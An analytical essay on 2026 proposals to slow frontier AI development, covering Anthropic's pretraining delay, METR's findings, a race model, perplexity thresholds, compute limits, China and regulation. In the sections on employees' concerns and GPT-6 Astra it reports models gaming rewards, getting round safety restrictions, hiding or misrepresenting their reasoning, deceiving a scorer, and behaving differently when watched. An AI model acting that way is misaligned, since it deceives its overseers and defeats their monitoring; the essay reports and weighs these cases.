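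Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the companies' promises to slow down have also unsettled some of their startup customers. A startup that has built its product on one developer's models may have planned for the next model to arrive on time.

But neither company went long without a new product. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering launching a model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The updates to Fable and Mythos came later, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

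These releases are consistent with Amodei's request, which was to slow the growth of capabilities, not to stop selling existing models. But they mean Anthropic has so far given up little revenue by postponing pretraining. Any loss will come when its next model reaches customers later than it otherwise would have, probably in 2027.

Investors did not seem alarmed. On the day the essay appeared, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to the Associated Press. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $200 billion, more than twice the $81 billion it had raised by selling shares that month.

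The day's gain doesn't show that investors were rewarding caution. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to several of them at the end of that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches puts the rise that morning at about 7%, so more than half of the day's gain came later, as the deadline for those purchases approached. Investors had also known about the delay since October from the prospectus. The share price is therefore very weak evidence of what the delay will cost, though it does show that the essay did not frighten many people into selling.

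### Can outsiders tell that a delay is real?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original schedule, and the company has not arranged for anyone to announce when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches therefore calls the delay a pause that people cannot see. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in the prospectus would be legally risky, but points out that the dates come only from the company.

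A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might be calling an ordinary gap between pretraining runs a pause. Developers do not pretrain models continuously, and Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on their later training. Another reader replied that faking such a public promise would be so outrageous that an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that the delay was only one of several costly measures, including moving many researchers away from capability work.

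Those transfers are better evidence of a sacrifice than the six weeks because they are harder to fake. A company can easily invent a schedule, but it cannot easily move more than 100 skilled people and still get their old work done. Outsiders cannot count those people either, but employees would notice if the transfers never happened.

OpenAI ended its September pause by restarting training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For those three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements could have believed the pause was still in force.

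Both companies have agreed to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which could in principle let them check schedules and staff transfers. Mowshowitz doubts the evaluators are getting all the access they were promised. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, which he thinks has made full access expensive and inconvenient to provide.

Critics also find the timing suspicious. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within a fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. Tech Trenches lists other warnings that came close to a product launch or a financial event, but admits that this does not prove anyone planned the timing. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI released models so often in 2026 that almost any warning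 would have come within a few weeks of a launch.

### Faster than a year earlier

METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, while the company was preparing to slow down. They reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and reports that about 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

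If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic could make no progress for six weeks and still make as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its earlier speed. At the bottom of METR's range, it would make about 60 weeks' worth. Even with a single six-week halt, Anthropic would therefore be moving faster than it did a year ago, and its progress has not actually stopped.

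METR's estimate has serious limits. Much real work lacks the clear goal and clear test of success that a well-specified task has. The programmer who writes Tech Trenches and uses Claude for coding found that some newer versions of Claude followed instructions less well during the same period. METR also considered its evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's visit ended before Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the largest staff transfers, so its findings do not show whether those measures will work.

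They do help explain why he chose the 14-day wait. If most of the acceleration comes from using AI to do research, keeping each new model out of capability research removes some of that acceleration. But researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks, and it may be nearly as useful, since METR found that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

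### Employees who want training to stop

Some of the people who build these models think the delays do not go far enough. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Today's summary of the Axios report, some employees believe their companies should stop training new models altogether, while others think they can still fix the problems. Some also fear that executives will put commercial interests ahead of safety.

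Their concern is mainly about both companies' unreleased models, which are reportedly far more capable than those on sale. Researchers have not found a reliable way to control how these models behave in internal tests. Reinforcement learning is part of the problem, because more capable models are better at earning rewards without doing what the developer wanted, sometimes by getting round safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to detect this, but some advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations.

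These are second-hand accounts from people Axios did not name, and two dozen sources cannot show what most employees at either company think. The accounts are worth taking seriously because staff can see unreleased models that outsiders can't. They also fit what OpenAI has published about its agents' attempts to deceive an automated scorer in July.

OpenAI told Axios that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and cited its delay of pretraining. It added that keeping a model inside the company does not automatically make it safe. Neither reply meets the demand to stop training, although OpenAI has twice shown that it can stop briefly.

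Anthropic's last point is correct, and it counts against relying on delayed releases. If a company trains stronger models but postpones their release, the gap widens between the models its staff use and those the public can examine. The public also goes without whatever the stronger models could do. For instance, an unreleased version of Claude reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

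One option under discussion is to offer such models only through scientific, mathematical and business applications instead of releasing their full capabilities to everyone. Scientists could then benefit from the models without fraudsters getting the same access. But the developer would still have to train, test and run the models, and those steps worry the employees who want training to stop.

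## Does it help if one developer waits while others go on?

Even if the employees who want to stop training persuaded their own company, its rivals could carry on. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company holds back, others can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. A careful company that falls behind may also leave a less careful one in the lead, so its caution could make a disaster more likely.

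Rodriguez's example is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused its largest training run to tighten security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. They said they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### A race in which safety costs speed

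In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how far competition would push developers to skimp on safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

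Every team values a safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins and has no reason to cut corners. A team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win by choosing just under *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader keeps its place only if overtaking is no better for the rival, which means

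*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and if *e* is 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. Less obviously, so does knowing more about one another. With an *e* of 1 and skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

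| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, one team's caution helps only if the others use some of the time it gives them to be careful too. Suppose the team with the 0.2 lead insists on a safety level of 0.5 and so loses the race. If its rival does no safety work, disaster is certain. But a rival that notices its advantage could choose a safety level of almost 0.3 and still win, and the chance of disaster would then be about 70%, compared with 80% in the original race.

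The model has a single finish line and one winner, and safety always slows developers down. Real developers release one model after another and sell many of them to customers who prefer reliable products. They can also copy each other's safety methods, which makes safety easier for everyone.

### Can a leader pull its rivals up?

Amodei replies that a developer can show that a responsible practice is possible and then make rivals want to copy it. He calls this the "Race to the Top", by which he doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

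This year, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI followed its example and promised the same, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But letting evaluators in does not by itself slow a company down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was putting off its next pretraining run.

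Amodei admits that although a company has more influence on others' safety practices if it leads, leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races at once, one to improve safety and one to build more capable AI. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the improvement is not worth the acceleration. He also notes that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works, though less powerfully.

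The disagreement is therefore about how much extra influence a company gains by being first, which nobody has measured. Amodei's recruiting stories are weak evidence, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. The company also told investors in its prospectus that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers write such sentences to prevent lawsuits, but this one doesn't help his case, because rivals deciding whether to slow down will read it too.

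### How much time does a wait gain?

A leading company that waits can delay the first arrival of a dangerous capability by no more than its lead over the next developer. Among American companies, that lead is rarely more than a few months.

A delay can also gain much less time than it lasts. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week delay to gain two or three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the gain.

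The group's median estimate is that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This estimate is very uncertain and may be too high, because it assumes that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this assumption generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could perhaps avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

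Cutting the computing power available for research might gain far more time. A forum post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates that progress would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. It gives an 80% chance that the slowdown would be between 3.5 and 8 times. The 18-month transition in Gan's scenario would then take about nine years, with a range of about five to twelve.

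*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a compatible result with a simpler model, in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon. But the model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, so the result offers little reassurance to anyone worried about that possibility.

### Waiting together

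If all the leading developers slowed down at once, none would fall behind the others, but they can't simply agree to do so. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law could treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The developers would probably need the government's involvement, and perhaps a new law.

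The idea of a shared limit isn't new. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate each year, with an international authority to inspect them. The main proposals of 2026 differ most in who would have the power to make a company wait:

| Proposal | Who decides | Who checks | If a company refuses |
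|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | A government agency | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | The agency blocks training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's shared standards | Developers by agreement, and eventually society | Not settled | No penalty proposed |
| AI Futures Project's computing limits | The government | Auditors inside the company, helped by whistleblowers | Penalties, not yet specified |

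### Amodei's five principles

Amodei would require a company to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would then examine the model. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that the company's safeguards worked as described. A waiting period would delay the use of each significantly stronger model in capability research.

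Amodei's fifth principle is the strictest. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each. It could block the training or use of a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggests giving this job to the AI safety body at NIST, the US standards institute. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they obey the law.

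Lifland supports the government's power to block models but expects disputes over how to use it, since the science of assessing these risks is still poor. Mowshowitz worries about companies that follow the rules only on paper. He thinks it would be hard to specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not game, and notes that Anthropic has already written one set of safety rules for California's law and kept another for its own use.

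A law would at least fix one weakness of the present arrangement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that companies let evaluators in voluntarily and can shut them out as soon as an audit threatens to delay training. Banks can't do this because their examiners have a legal right of access, which is why Amodei uses bank supervision as his model.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some politicians want to go further: Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

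### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed two principles for common standards. The first is that the industry should limit how much more intelligent superintelligence becomes than people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test should be whether people can still monitor the model.

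OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. A model reads a text it has not trained on and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's scores, measured on its own internal code:

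| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

The last column is a conversion using the geometric mean. The scores change much less than the models' abilities do, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki thinks this is a reason to track perplexity. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, but researchers have used perplexity since before GPT-2. He expects AI could produce a rapid series of major improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, probably faster than researchers can improve monitoring.

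He also lists weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and developers measure it on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so it can score worse without being a worse model. Microsoft has published a directly comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models, but only because it divided text the same way and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Measuring the error per byte of text would remove the token problem, but rivals would still have to share test data and trust one another not to train on it.

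Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, though it must be above zero because text is never completely predictable. If it were 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Progress would look slower on the chart even as each small gain became more important.

The most serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have held back very little until late 2025. Developers who reached such a limit today could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that worries some of their own staff. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity,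 and the limit would depend heavily on which ones it used.

Pachocki's proposal also does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. Altman calls the wider plan a high-level idea and agrees that the details will matter a lot. Until developers settle them, publishing the scores mainly shows rivals how far ahead OpenAI is. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But developers can hardly agree on a common limit without it, and Ajeya Cotra of METR is among those who want other companies to publish their scores too.

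### Limits on computing power for research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the resources companies put into research than judge the results. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests, as an example, that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models stronger. Customers would keep the AI they have, and companies would keep earning money from it.

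Auditors would struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, so the group suggests a simpler test. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used it for capability research would pay for the work and share the benefits with every competitor. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and researchers would then learn less about the newest models.

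Another option would let companies use an AI model in research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei's. Models would then usually reach the public before they helped build their successors.

The group's fourth option is closer to Amodei's thresholds. Independent assessors would examine each company's safety case, a documented argument that its work is acceptably safe, and estimate the risk the company creates. The government would set a maximum risk for each company, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

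In August the group thought a well-run version of this option would be ideal. It would reward companies for choosing safer methods and slow them most when their models were most dangerous, whereas a fixed limit on computing power would cause most of its delay earlier, when models are weaker. By December the group was arguing that safety cases are not the right way to slow development now. It had already warned in its earlier essay that risk estimates are subjective, that companies will press the assessors to find little risk, and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company. Auditors can check a share of computing power far more easily than a safety case, and the same share would apply to everyone.

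Companies might also get around computing limits by preparing training data in advance, or by having a customer generate data and send it back. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations. Separately, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on research computing and a rising tax on computing below the cap. The cap is for dangers that could arise suddenly, and the tax is for social harms that grow more gradually.

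If companies and governments cannot yet agree on what proves a model safe, a crude limit that auditors can measure is probably the better way to gain time. Somebody will still have to decide when to lift it, which will require the same judgement about safety that the limit was meant to postpone.

### Would China take the lead?

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. How long the United States could safely wait depends on how far ahead it is and on whether China would keep developing AI at its current pace.

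ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. The article adds roughly two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. Amodei believes the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Some comparisons make it look smaller. HotAir reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 4 November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra, scored only 0.6 points lower than Astra on one index.

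But Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. They train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and they buy training data similar to what American companies bought months earlier, at a much lower price. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies close half of that gap. If American companies held back their releases for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from the new models, and the gap might hardly change.

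Limits on research would reduce the lead more. ChinaTalk expects them to use up a good part of it, though probably not all. The AI Futures Project estimates that Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, for example, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That would use up roughly 40% to 70% of a seven-to-nine-month lead if China did not slow down at all, and less if it did.

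These estimates are uncertain, and they depend on how much China can still copy. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences keep working, an American slowdown will do less to slow China, but the United States should also have a longer lead, and so more time it could use to slow down.

Competition from China is therefore a weak objection to waiting a few months but a strong one to waiting the many years that Lifland wants, as he recognises. A wait that long would probably need the international deal he hopes for, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has been encouraging. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook".

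### Do the rules protect the companies that propose them?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him set the pace because Anthropic is winning the race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar objection in a reaction quoted by Freedom Bunker. He argues that large companies can afford the lawyers that AI rules require, and will write the rules to suit themselves. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

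Amodei replies that the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. That depends on how much computing power a model must use to count as frontier. HotAir, which is openly hostile to Amodei, published a claim that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold at 10²⁵ training calculations, while today's leading models take about 10²⁷. If that is accurate, the law would cover developers that use a hundredth of the leaders' computing power. The objection is easy to check against a bill's text, and raising the threshold would resolve it.

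A rule that in practice covered only frontier companies would help smaller ones in one way, by making the leaders wait while others caught up. It could also protect the leaders from one another by preserving their current ranking. The choice of auditors matters too, because few people outside the frontier companies have the necessary expertise, and many who do have worked with those companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress sensibly propose that no such rule should put more cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm.

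### What the law requires now

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China makes developers prove that a frontier model is safe before they train it. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model, but companies do not need their approval first. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety rules, but lets them decide how strict those rules are. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

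China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules from 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content and does not show that people can control the model. It also does not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

The US government has been stopping releases without such a law. The policy group ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Without stated criteria, a company can't know what evidence would be enough, and the public can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to everyone.

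Legislation may take a long time. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, but another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Democrats will control both houses from January, with 56 seats in the Senate, but Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that they need 60 votes to end debate and 67 to overcome a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance. One would require companies to protect their model weights against theft before they train more powerful models, though it would not require them to solve alignment first.
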